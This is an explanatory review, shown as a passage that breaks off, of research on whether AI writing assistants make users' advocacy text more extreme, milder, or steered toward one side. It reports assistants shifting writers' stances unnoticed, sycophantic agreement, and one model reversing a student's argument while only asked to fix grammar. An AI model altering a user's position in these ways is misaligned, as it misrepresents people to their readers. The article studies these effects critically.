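# Do AI writing assistants amplify or temper the positions people bring to advocacy writing?

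## What a writing assistant can change in an argument

A writing assistant is an AI system, based on a large language model, that suggests, drafts or rewrites text for a person. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do this on request, and many email programs and word processors have an assistant built in. People use these tools for all kinds of prose, including advocacy writing, which is text meant to win support for a position or redress for a grievance, such as a petition, a complaint, an opinion piece or a letter to an official. People who write such texts already hold a view, often with some feeling behind it. Researchers have studied how assistants affect that view and feeling, and their findings conflict.

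Writing ranks with practical guidance and information-seeking as a leading use of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and more than a billion people use the product. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, counts a written deliverable such as a document or a presentation as the main output of about a third of conversations in its chat and Cowork products. Documents and reports alone account for 15%, and email drafts for 7% of the conversations about work. These figures come from company logs, which cover only each company's own customers. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people in six countries in mid-2025 and found that 21% had used generative AI in the past week to create media, a category that includes text, images, video and code. None of these sources counts advocacy separately from other writing, so the amount that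 passes through an assistant is unknown.

An invented example shows what is at stake. A tenant writes to a landlord:

> The wall in my son's room is black and has been since October. I've rung four times. Nobody came. He coughs all night because of your damp. You people don't care who gets ill as long as the rent comes in. Fix it this week or I want money off.

The tenant then asks a chatbot to improve the letter. One plausible version opens with "I am writing to raise a concern about damp in one of the bedrooms", says the problem "may be affecting" the child, and asks for an inspection at the landlord's earliest convenience. Another, just as fluent, accuses the landlord of "wilful neglect" that "has caused a respiratory illness" and threatens legal action within seven days.

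The most obvious difference is in stance, meaning which side of an issue a person or text takes and how strongly. The tenant blames the landlord outright, while the polite version blames nobody. Extremity is a stance's distance from the neutral midpoint, whichever side it is on, so a landlord's flat denial could be as extreme as the tenant's accusation. The versions also differ in confidence, with "because of your damp" becoming "may be" in one and "has caused" in the other. The polite letter leaves out the anger about the rent and two facts a housing officer would want to know, the month and the number of calls. The fierce letter adds a diagnosis that no doctor has made. The demand also changes, from a repair this week or a rent reduction to an inspection at some unspecified time in the polite letter and a lawsuit in the fierce one.

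An AI assistant can shift an argument's stance, confidence and anger in different directions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had British adults write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. On scales of 0 to 100, readers judged the same writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when AI had helped, but 3.7 points less angry. Asking only whether a text was toned down is therefore unhelpful, because an assistant can reduce the anger without moderating the stance.

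### Four ways of working

How much an assistant can alter depends a good deal on what the writer hands over.

With inline autocomplete, the writer lets the assistant draft only a little text at a time. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues built a typical version for the experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). When a writer paused for three quarters of a second, the editor requested a continuation from the language model. About a second and a half after the pause, grey text began to appear letter by letter, eventually reaching at least two sentences. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different suggestion, or keep typing. A tenant who paused after typing "The wall in my son's room" would see a possible continuation of the complaint.

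Inline suggestions may not be the safest arrangement, even though nothing enters the letter without the tenant's consent. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 writers over replays of their sessions and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. They regard inline suggestions as the most common way for AI text to get into people's writing. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out their own ideas. The writers then spent their effort on judging and elaborating the suggestions, and felt in full control throughout. Jakesch and colleagues had already used the term "latent persuasion" for the wider phenomenon, in which an assistant influences a writer's views by making some opinions easier to express than others.

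Drafting from notes gives the assistant far more room than rewriting a full draft. If the tenant supplies "damp, son's room, since October, rang 4 times, want repair", the notes fix some facts and a demand, but the model has to choose every sentence, how certain to sound and how heated to be. A full draft should constrain it more, because it already shows the writer's certainty and temper. Röttger and colleagues measured the difference by varying what the model received. Averaged over 20 scales of reader judgement, the AI-assisted paragraph differed from the writer's own by 10.5 points when the model had only a number for the writer's agreement with a proposition. Adding the writer's reasons as bullet points barely reduced the difference, to 10.2. It was 6.0 when the model had the writer's whole paragraph and an instruction to "improve" it, and 4.8 when the instruction was to "rewrite" it.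 Because the 20 scales include clarity and informativeness as well as stance and anger, these figures show how much room each way of working leaves the assistant, but not the direction in which it changes the text.

Writers could in principle regain control of the argument by editing. Röttger and colleagues asked paid participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and they changed it in only 23% of cases, mostly in small ways. Someone in a real dispute with a landlord may well edit more carefully than a paid participant with an assigned topic.

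The wording of the request also matters. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), a study of academic prose, found that recent GPT models add many qualifications when a user asks them to check a text's claims, especially if the text will go to reviewers, but not when the user asks them to polish it. Academics value caution, so the result may not apply to a tenant's letter about damp. But a tenant who asks "is this all right to send?" could plausibly get a more hesitant letter than one who asks for better English.

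Some people discuss an issue with the assistant before drafting anything, so it may shape all of the final text even if it writes none of it. *What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?* (2026) tested a set of AI personas meant to help people reflect on an issue. One participant described discussing a topic until the AI "had produced a viewpoint I thought I could adopt", and then pasting it in. Another let AI do little more than correct typos in anything meant for the public. Conversation can also lead to sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or validate the user when this is not warranted. Sycophancy may make writers less inclined to work on a draft. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people added about 7 words on average after mildly sycophantic feedback and about 15 after objective feedback, although the finished texts did not differ detectably in quality.

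*Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to compare these arrangements. It reviews 109 papers on AI writing support and sorts the designs into structured guidance, guided exploration, active co-writing (which includes autocomplete) and critical feedback. It then matches them to an older psychological model that divides writing into planning what to say, "translating" the plan into sentences, reviewing the result, and monitoring the process. An assistant that drafts from notes takes over the translating, and one that rewrites a draft takes over much of the reviewing. A conversation beforehand affects the planning. In the paper's interviews with 15 writers, those who cared most about content, such as academics, wanted to keep the planning for themselves. Most people with a grievance presumably care more about the content than the prose.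 If so, the conversation is the most intrusive of the four arrangements, though it may leave the fewest traces in the letter.

### The text, the reader and the writer

Studies of assistants report "effects on opinion", and the phrase covers three different measurements.

One way to measure a change in an argument is to examine only the text. Jakesch and colleagues had participants write posts about whether social media is good for society, then split the posts into sentences and had crowd workers mark each one as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. Other researchers use software classifiers to label the text.

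An assistant can also change what readers infer about the writer. Röttger and colleagues define distortion as a systematic difference between how readers see a writer through AI-assisted text and through the writer's own text. This includes much more than the writer's opinions. Readers in their study also guessed that AI-assisted writers were better educated and had higher incomes, and a tenant might have mixed feelings about giving a landlord that impression.

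The remaining measurement is what the writer believes afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed their participants after the writing task, delaying the central question so that people would be less likely to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. They compared those who had used an assistant with a control group who had written unaided.

A result at one of these levels does not show what happens at the others. The tenant may send the polite letter and still be furious. A confident tone may lead a reader to think a writer is an extremist, even though the position in the text has barely changed. A long conversation with an agreeable chatbot could harden the tenant's view of the landlord without changing a letter already written.

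### A map from the writer's stance to the text's

There are four answers to what assistants do, and there is some evidence for each. They may amplify, moving a text further from neutral than the writer's own stance. They may temper, moving a text closer to neutral or making it less angry, which the readers' ratings above show are different effects. They may steer, moving all texts on an issue in one direction, whatever the writer's side. Or they may mirror, returning the writer's stance unchanged or affirming it in conversation.

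*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models how opinions spread through a social network. Its notation can describe exactly how an assistant changes a writer's stance, though not how it changes anger, facts or demands. Let x be the writer's stance on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), with 0.5 as neutral, and let y be the stance of the resulting text. The assistant is then a function, y = f(x).

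Suppose the tenant's neighbours start a petition for a rule requiring landlords to repair damp within two weeks. A moderate supporter's position is 0.70 and a moderate opponent's is 0.30. The slopes below are made up for illustration.

| What the assistant does | Rule | Supporter at 0.70 | Opponent at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | y = x | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Amplifies | y = 0.5 + 1.3(x − 0.5) | 0.76 | 0.24 |
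| Tempers | y = 0.5 + 0.7(x − 0.5) | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Steers towards 0.9 | y = 0.8x + 0.2(0.9) | 0.74 | 0.42 |

The supporter starts 0.20 above the midpoint. Amplifying increases that distance to 0.26, and tempering reduces it to 0.14. Steering instead mixes four parts of the writer's stance with one part of a fixed stance of 0.9, which gives 0.56 + 0.18 = 0.74 for the supporter and 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42 for the opponent.

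This steering assistant looks like an amplifier to the supporter and a tempering assistant to the opponent. The supporter's score of 0.74 would be hard to distinguish from the 0.76 produced by a true amplifier in any experiment of ordinary size, so a researcher needs writers from both sides to identify steering. Amplifying widens the gap between the two texts from 0.40 to 0.52, and tempering narrows it to 0.28, but both leave the average at 0.50. Steering narrows the gap to 0.32 and raises the average to 0.58.

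It can also move a text to the other side of the issue. For example, a very mild opponent's text at 0.45 would come out at 0.54. Tsirtsis and colleagues left such reversals out of their main analysis because they reasonably assumed that few people would post a text that contradicts their own position. They got similar results when they included the reversals.

Tempering and steering both fit the linear form y = mx + (1 − m)ν, where x is the writer's own stance, y is the stance after the assistant's changes, ν (the Greek letter nu) is the one stance the assistant leaves unchanged, and m, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the writer's stance. The assistant pulls writers towards the middle when ν is 0.5 and towards one camp when ν is 0.9, so tempering is steering towards neutrality. Amplifying does not fit, because it needs m to be above 1. It also needs a ceiling, since a writer at 0.90 would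 otherwise land at 1.02, beyond the end of the scale.

The map is hard to apply in practice because x, the writer's starting position, is hard to measure. Tsirtsis and colleagues infer it from the text the person wrote unaided, and score both texts by classifiers' confidence that a text is in favour. Making a muddled post clearer can therefore raise its score even if the author's position hasn't changed. A draft can also be weaker than the belief behind it. A tenant with little practice at writing letters may understate their conviction, and an assistant that "amplifies" the draft might then bring it closer to what they believe. Röttger and colleagues asked writers who preferred the AI's paragraph to their own why they did, and in 52% of cases they said it reflected their opinion better. Some of these writers were probably right, though others may have been flattered by the fluent prose.

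The first draft is therefore a doubtful standard for judging help. Calibrated assistance means improving a text while keeping its stance, feeling and factual claims where the writer would want them if properly informed. On reflection, the tenant might want to remove the insult about the rent but keep the mention of the four phone calls.

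## The case that assistants make positions stronger

The best evidence for amplification comes from Röttger and colleagues, four researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute who ran five connected studies between June 2025 and June 2026. The main study compares readers' impressions of the same person's writing with and without AI assistance, so nobody needs to know the writer's true position. If readers consistently place the AI-assisted text further from neutral, the assistant has amplified the writer's position, at least as readers perceive it.

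### The main experiment

The team recruited 1,501 British adults online, matching the census on age, gender and race. Each wrote about three political propositions drawn at random from a pool of 100. The researchers took the underlying issues from real conversations between people and AI models, and included as many left-wing propositions as right-wing ones. One proposition was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for all eligible citizens.

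For each proposition, a writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and then expanded these into a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model, chosen at random from Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT, next wrote a paragraph on the person's behalf. It worked from the rating, the bullet points or the full paragraph, also chosen at random. The writer could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Finally, they said which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

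A separate group of 10,017 British adults read the results. Each rated ten paragraphs, and a typical paragraph had about ten readers. The researchers did not tell them who wrote each paragraph or mention AI. Readers answered 29 questions about each paragraph and its author. Twenty of these used scales from 0 to 100 for qualities such as clarity, confidence and anger, and the other nine included guesses at the writer's education, income and race.

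The main analysis compares a writer's own paragraph with the AI's paragraph, including any edits the writer made. It leaves out the 16% of cases in which the writer clearly preferred their own text, since few people would send a version they liked less. The results held when the team put those cases back, when they ignored the edits, and when they counted only the first paragraph each reader saw, before tiredness or comparison with other paragraphs could affect the reader's judgement. The team departed in two ways from the plan they had published beforehand. They merged edited AI paragraphs with unedited ones, instead of treating them separately, to make the findings easier to interpret. They had also planned to analyse how much writers changed each paragraph, but edits were so rare and small that the main analysis counts only whether a writer made any.

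### More extreme, less angry

With AI assistance, writers seemed 4.3 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.4 points more confident. The estimates differ by less than a point between versions of the paper.

The 4.3-point effect on extremity was much smaller than the effect on how informative the paragraphs seemed, which was 22.7 points. Clarity and relevance each rose by eight or nine points. Confidence ratings for unaided paragraphs had a standard deviation of about 24 points, and AI moved the average rating by roughly a third of that. The effect on extremity was smaller in points than the effect on confidence, but it was far too consistent to be chance.

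The emotional changes went the other way. Writers seemed 3.2 points less angry and 8.9 points more hopeful. They also seemed friendlier, more optimistic and less disgusted.

Suppose a supporter of the damp petition writes, "I'm sick of landlords getting away with this, though I suppose some of them can't afford the repairs." An assistant might rewrite this as, "Landlords must face a firm legal deadline, because damp homes endanger children and prompt repairs benefit everyone." The new sentence is calmer and more one-sided because it drops both the irritation and the concession to poorer landlords. This invented example shows how a single rewrite can produce both of the changes that readers reported.

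AI also made the writers seem more alike. Ratings of confidence varied less for AI-assisted paragraphs than for unaided ones (a standard deviation of 20.5 versus 24.1), and 22 of the 29 measures showed a similar narrowing. The assistants therefore moved people toward a common style, more assertive than the average person's own, rather than exaggerating each person's individual style.

Political comments on Reddit may show a similar effect. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from the site's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment's political slant by looking for words and phrases that Democrats or Republicans had favoured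 in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" and "gas prices". After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, while hostility and toxicity fell slightly on both sides. The change in slant was only 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1, but scores cluster so tightly that the researchers equate it with moving a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Most of the change came from people who had commented less often, and their comments also began to look more like AI text.

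This is weak support for amplification, mainly because nobody knows which commenters used ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues inferred it from signs such as length and from a detector that estimates how likely a text is to be written by a human. The detector gave the average comment a 28.6% chance of being human, although ChatGPT was available for only three of the twelve months in the data, so it evidently misjudged a great deal of human writing. The before-and-after comparison does not depend on the detector, but the explanation does. Wang and colleagues think that AI-assisted replies echoed the posts they answered, which made people more partisan among allies and milder among opponents. That would be closer to sycophancy than to an assistant strengthening the user's own view. They also found notable changes in hostility and toxicity, but not in anger.

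### What writers want and what they accept

The British writers could have undone the changes, but they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most edits left the text about 96% the same. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, with no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraphs, so saving effort can hardly explain the choice.

Yet these same people disliked some of what they were accepting. Röttger and colleagues asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that they would be okay with AI making their writing seem different in various ways. The average was 81 for seeming clearer, 73 for seeming more informative, and 35 for making their political stances seem more extreme.

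Writers objected less to being made to seem more moderate than to being made to seem more extreme. When the team later built a tool to reduce distortion, they set the penalty for each kind of change in proportion to the share of writers who objected to it. Judging by the penalties, about 69% objected to seeming more extreme and about 45% to seeming more moderate. People asked about AI in general, with no campaign of their own in progress, may answer differently from someone trying to get a wall repaired.

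People may endorse text that does something they object to because they don't know it happens, or because they know and accept it for the sake of other benefits. The second study, in late 2025, tested the first explanation by repeating the procedure with 669 new writers. Most of them saw a pop-up warning that they had to acknowledge twice, once before editing the AI's paragraph and once before choosing between the two versions. One group read that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. Another read about welcome effects such as clarity, a third read about both, and a control group saw no warning. None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited or how often they preferred the AI's text. In the control group, those rates were 23% and 58%.

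Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation, which seems too strong. The warning described a general tendency and did not point to any sentence that had become harsher or lost a qualification. The 4.3-point shift is an average over thousands of paragraphs and would be hard to see in a single one, even for someone looking for it. Each warning also went to fewer than 200 people, so the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed also did not notice the influence of inline suggestions, and were reassured that they could always edit. People could believe a warning about AI in general and still think the paragraph in front of them was fine.

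The idea of a trade-off has more direct support. Across the scales, the changes writers found more acceptable tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.67. Someone who accepts an AI paragraph thus gets a big improvement along with a smaller change they would rather avoid. When the team made the models' output less extreme, writers liked it less. These explanations are compatible, since a person can accept an unwanted change in principle without seeing how large it is in a given text.

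People who write for a living can also edit AI drafts lightly. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of scientific abstracts, found that researchers made substantially fewer edits when the abstract came from AI. Their trust in AI and their experience with it made little difference. The study attributes the gap mainly to properties of the text, such as readability. Even an expert may see few obvious places to start changing a fluent draft.

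### Trust and persuasion

Looking more extreme could cost an advocate their audience. In the last two studies, however, readers responded better to the AI-assisted text.

In the fourth study, Röttger and colleagues had 802 new readers play a trust game. In each round, a reader could give any part of 20p to the author of a paragraph. The researchers told readers that the author would receive three times that amount and could choose to return some, so those who expected the author to play fair had reason to give more. The team actually paid everyone a fixed return at the end. In the fifth study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. For comparison, they also read a paragraph on an unrelated subject such as coral reefs.

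Both studies used the same 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main experiment. Each pair contained a writer's own text and the AI-assisted version. AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer a great deal in half the pairs and very little in the other half.

| Advantage of AI-assisted text | All pairs | Little distortion | Much distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money given to the author, out of 20p | +1.56p | +0.58p | +2.49p |
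| Movement towards the paragraph's position, in points out of 100 | +1.41 | None detectable | +2.87 |

AI-assisted text was therefore more persuasive than the writer's own only where the distortion was high. The study cannot establish that distortion makes text persuasive, although Röttger and colleagues lean towards that conclusion when they say the effects "follow specifically from distortive AI". The researchers selected the pairs by how much the ratings had changed, and did not assign high or low distortion at random. The ratings had changed most where the writer's own paragraph was weak, and AI-assisted text would plausibly have its largest advantage over a weak paragraph anyway.

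"Distortion" is also a broad measure here, averaging the change across all 20 scales, and the largest changes were in qualities like informativeness. A tenant whose rewritten letter includes the dates and phone calls in good order might win more trust for that reason alone, even if the stronger stance has no effect or puts the landlord off. To separate the two effects, researchers would need versions of a text that differ in extremity but are equally clear and informative.

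Even so, if amplified text works better, individual writers may gain from it. Those with a reason to object would be the readers who lose out, such as officials trying to judge from a pile of letters how strongly the public feels.

### Why assistants might do this

Röttger and colleagues suggest that the cause is how companies train the models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers collect people's judgements of which of two responses is better. They typically train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict these judgements, and then adjust the first model so that its responses score well. If the people judging like answers that sound informed, confident and upbeat, the model will learn to write that way, including when it writes on someone else's behalf. This could explain both the firmer stance and the loss of anger, but it is a conjecture, because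 none of the five studies varied how a model was trained.

Some indirect evidence suggests that assistants make positions stronger. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express doubt, describes tests in which reward models gave negative scores to statements with hedges such as "I think". A model trained on those scores would tend to delete such phrases from a petition. But the same reward models also scored plain statements above emphatic ones. Training of this kind could turn "landlords should probably repair damp faster" into "landlords should repair damp faster", and has no obvious way of adding an accusation of "wilful neglect". It explains the rise in confidence better than the rise in extremity, though removing "probably" increases both to some extent.

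Reward models also have preferences that people do not share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that these models favoured structured responses 89.5% of the time and longer ones 60.1% of the time. For vague or jargon-heavy text, their choices differed from people's in more than half of cases. An assistant might therefore pick up habits that its human judges did not ask for. Vagueness would tend to blur a writer's position, so preference training probably does not push only towards stronger claims.

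Models may also exaggerate the kind of person they are writing for. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had models imitate 1,186 real users of X replying to posts about the 2024 US election. The models were given either only the user's political leaning or the user's profile and a sample of their past posts. The richer material made the replies more consistent with the user's politics, but also more extreme and more toxic. In one comparison, the share of replies written for politically neutral users that were actually neutral fell from 71% to 13%.

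Nobody in that study was getting help with their own writing, and toxicity rose, whereas anger fell in the British experiment. The tasks may explain the difference. An instruction to imitate a partisan on X invites insults, unlike a request for a paragraph explaining an opinion. If so, exaggeration could make the stance more extreme in both settings, while the kind of text determines the tone. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same writers' notes to a model before and after preference training and having readers rate both sets of paragraphs.

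### Doubts about the evidence

The experiment differs from real advocacy in ways that could make its estimates too high or too low. The researchers assigned the topics. The writers cared somewhat about them, giving median ratings out of 100 of 65 for the issue's importance and 74 for confidence in their own opinion, but probably few cared as much as a parent worried about a child's health. Röttger and colleagues accept that people with more at stake may edit more carefully, which would reduce the distortion. Such people might also start with a more extreme position, leaving less room for it to become more extreme, and with more anger for an assistant to remove.

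The unaided paragraphs were also at a disadvantage because people typed them into a survey and were then invited to revise only the AI's version. Someone writing to the council about a serious problem might write two or three drafts, which would presumably reduce the assistant's lead in clarity. The type of text may matter too, since other researchers have found that essays became more neutral with AI help.

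All the writers and readers lived in the UK, and people elsewhere may have different expectations about how forcefully to state a political view. The models date from the first half of 2025, and the newer ones that have since replaced them may behave differently. Two results suggest that the effect could last. Models from three companies shifted readers' impressions in the same direction, and the polarising effect appeared again with new writers the following winter, although with the same three models.

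A harder problem is that writers may seem more extreme partly because their writing is clearer. Readers who can't tell what a muddled writer thinks will probably place them near the middle of the scale, and will rightly rate them as more extreme once an assistant states the same view plainly. The ratings are compatible with this, since writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem clearer, with a correlation of 0.52, and the distortion was larger where the original paragraph was weaker.

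Röttger and colleagues' supplementary material contains a good reply to the objection that assistants only make positions clearer. The writers had answered some of the same questions about themselves that readers answered about them, so the team could check how accurate the readers' impressions were. AI assistance made readers less accurate, but if the assistants had only been removing confusion, accuracy should have improved. The check covers several questions, including how confident the writer was, so clarity could still account for part of the change in extremity. However, the drop in accuracy is hard to reconcile with the writers' own views, since about half of those who preferred the AI's paragraph said that it reflected their opinion better. A writer's approval is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has preserved their position.

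## The case that assistants soften positions and tone

Röttger and colleagues found that assistants made political paragraphs more one-sided, but another experiment found more neutral essays among people who relied heavily on AI. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 100 native English speakers living in the United States wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write without AI and let the other 55 use a chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, however they liked. GPT-4o then judged whether each essay was for, against or neutral. Among people who let the chatbot write much of their text, the proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among those who had no AI.

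This is a relative increase. If 40% of the unaided essays had been neutral, for example, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be. The difference is statistically significant, but there were only about 27 heavy users, so each of their essays counts for nearly four percentage points.

The published transcripts suggest how a position can soften. One participant asked the chatbot for one side of the argument: "How does money lead to happiness?" The chatbot first called the relationship "complex and multifaceted", then listed seven ways money helps, and then warned that the benefit tends to level off at around the median income. The participant's essay said that money can certainly lead to happiness but "is not the primary factor".

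Another participant asked for help making a draft clearer. The draft said "you can clearly see that money is not a necessity for happiness", although it later qualified this. The chatbot proposed a new conclusion, which said the question "may not be" whether money leads to happiness but whether financial stability is essential to it. The finished essay adopted that idea, described money as "not strictly necessary", and ended by saying that the answer may depend entirely on the individual. A third participant asked for feedback on a draft, received mostly praise, and kept the original argument.

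### Who relied on the chatbot

Access to the chatbot was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Abdulhai and colleagues counted people as light users if they said AI had written less than 40% of their text and their chat logs were consistent with that. Of the 55, 28 were light users, including the three in the transcripts above. Twelve people refused to let the chatbot write any of the essay.

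Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness has more reason to let a chatbot do the writing, and would also be more likely to write a neutral essay unaided. The questionnaire before the task covered attitudes to AI and writing but not money, so the researchers cannot tell whether heavy users started out more neutral than other participants. They accept that laziness or low motivation may have led some people to rely on the chatbot.

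The safest comparison would be between all 55 people who were offered the chatbot and all 45 who were not, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average. Abdulhai and colleagues do not report this comparison. If heavy use caused the neutrality, and light users were neutral about as often as the control group, the increase across all 55 would be roughly 34%, which could easily go undetected in a study of this size. If the heavy users were people with weaker opinions, the light users would be less neutral than the control group, and the overall difference would be close to zero.

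Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, though they were as satisfied with them as the control group. This suggests that the chatbot noticeably changed their voice, which is different from changing their opinions. The topic also matters, because "it depends" is a sensible answer to a question about money and happiness, and nobody in the study had a grievance. A tenant complaining about a wall that has turned black has less room to be neutral about whether it is damp.

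### Changes to finished drafts

The same researchers avoided the problem of self-selection in a second study by giving models drafts that people had already written. In 2021, 86 university students had each drafted an essay for or against self-driving cars, suitable as an opinion piece in a local newspaper. An expert had commented on every draft, and the students had then revised their essays. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the one the student had made before ChatGPT existed.

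The researchers measured changes in meaning by converting each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts with similar meanings close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further and mostly in the same direction.

Some of the changes reversed the student's argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, instructed to revise for grammar, changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and the second to say that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The revision contradicts the student's reason and turns a doubt about the technology into a question of timing.

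A request for better grammar is usually safer than this example implies. The models in the main analysis also received the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they had some reason to alter the argument. Without those comments, grammar edits changed the meaning only about a third as much. On one measure, the average shift for GPT-5-mini fell from 0.042 to 0.013. Abdulhai and colleagues' label of "minimal" edits is also misleading, because the instruction was to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which many people would read as a request for a thorough rewrite.

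It is also doubtful that these revisions count as tempering. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the essays moved towards support for self-driving cars, though they illustrate this with examples and do not count how many changed sides. In another example, a student gave four arguments against the cars before supporting them. GPT-5-mini reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is "imperfect" and called further investment "the responsible course". An opponent's essay became milder and a supporter's became stronger, as would be expected if the model were steering essays towards support for the cars.

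The results on emotion are even harder to explain as simple softening, which should have made negative words rarer, not more common. The researchers counted words that a standard dictionary associates with positive or negative feeling. In a general revision, the models used 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative ones, while the students' own revisions typically changed each category by less than 5%. (The paper's introduction overstates these figures, saying that both roughly doubled.)

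However, counting words is a crude way to measure feeling. The models cut pronouns by 40–60% and used many more adjectives, and a text with fewer words like "it" and more words like "fatal" will score as more emotional even if it reads like a report. The loss of pronouns may matter more to someone with a complaint, such as the tenant, whose best evidence is personal experience ("I've rung four times"). In the first study, people who wrote unaided were more likely to argue from personal experience, while heavy chatbot users relied more on statistics and expert opinion.

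Abdulhai and colleagues looked for similar changes in professional writing, where people have more reason to be careful. They chose about 9,000 papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference, each with one review that detection software classed as human-written and one it classed as AI-generated. The AI reviews differed from the human ones in what they criticized at least as much as in how mild the criticism was. Their scores were slightly more generous, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. They included complaints about unclear writing less often, but concerns that a method might not work in other settings or at a larger scale more often.

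### Politer emails and fainter anger

The evidence on tone is more consistent, and some of it predates ChatGPT. Arnold and colleagues studied predictive text, and Hohenstein and colleagues studied smart replies, the short ready-made answers that some email and messaging apps offer. Smart replies let people send "Sounds great!" with one tap, while a complaint has to be typed out. Bhat and colleagues summarise this early work as showing that people write more positively when a tool's suggestions lean positive.

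Today's assistants can change the tone of a whole message. For *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players act as a human resources officer and write emails about awkward situations at work. In one, they have to refuse a new employee a private office without dampening his enthusiasm for the job. GPT-4o plays the recipient and decides whether the email succeeds. The researchers collected more than 600 emails by people and by models, and had another model score them from 1 to 7 for empathy and formality.

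The models nearly always wrote formal, empathetic emails, while the players' emails ranged from warm to curt. When models rewrote the players' emails, they made them more formal and empathetic, and the emails furthest from that style changed the most. This pattern matches the linear formula for tempering and steering, applied to tone instead of stance. Some of the curt emails came from players annoyed at having failed several times. Those players are the game's closest equivalent to a tenant who has phoned four times without result.

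The rewritten emails often worked better. In the private office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded about 40% of the time when they wrote alone and nearly always when they rewrote a person's email. The task was to say no, so the rewrites presumably kept the refusal while changing the tone. But an AI model judged the emails, so a real employee might have reacted differently.

This politeness can also be hard to turn off. Nguyen and colleagues told a small version of the Qwen model to rewrite emails to score 1 out of 7 for both empathy and formality. It failed until they showed it blunt emails written by people. The researchers note that a customer may need to word a complaint very strongly to get it through a bureaucracy.

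Apple's writing tools offer Rewrite, Friendly, Professional and Concise options. Soumik, Hasan and Shahid (2025), in *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy*, tested whether these options could hide a writer's emotions from emotion-detection software. They applied every option to 40 texts per emotion from each of two collections. One detector recognised anger in all of the original angry texts from the first collection, but in no more than 60% of them after the Professional option and no more than 40% after Friendly. Rewrite had a moderate effect, and Concise had very little.

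Happiness faded along with anger. After the Professional option was applied, another detector's error rate on happy texts rose from just over 10% to more than 85%. The tool therefore seems to flatten feeling in general rather than replace anger with cheerfulness. No people read the texts, though, and detectors trained on casual messages may do badly on formal prose even when a person would still hear the anger in it. The British readers in Röttger and colleagues' study provide better evidence on this point, and they also found AI-assisted writers less angry.

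The Reddit study by Wang and colleagues is weaker evidence that assistants soften tone than it first appears. Hostility and toxicity fell mainly among the most active commenters, whose writing showed the least sign of AI. Among less active commenters, the change in toxicity was too small to distinguish from zero. Hostility also fell in comments that the detector classed as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments changed the forum's norms and other people adapted. But the forum may have calmed down for unrelated reasons, such as the end of the midterm election campaign three weeks before ChatGPT's release.

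### Softening the tone without changing the position

In all of these cases, a milder tone might also make the position milder. In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), Argyle and colleagues tested whether AI can change one without the other. They recruited Americans to discuss gun regulation in an online chat with someone who disagreed with them. In the control condition, pairs talked without help. In the other condition, one member of each pair received occasional help from GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT.

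After a person wrote a message but before they sent it, GPT-3 offered three ways to rephrase it. The person could send one of these, send the original, or edit any of them. Their partner received no suggestions. Participants answered the same questions about gun regulation before and after the chat. Afterwards they also rated the quality of the conversation and answered questions about "democratic reciprocity", roughly a willingness to respect political opponents and let them have their say. To measure tone, the researchers scored the rephrased messages on five features of politeness and compared them with the original messages.

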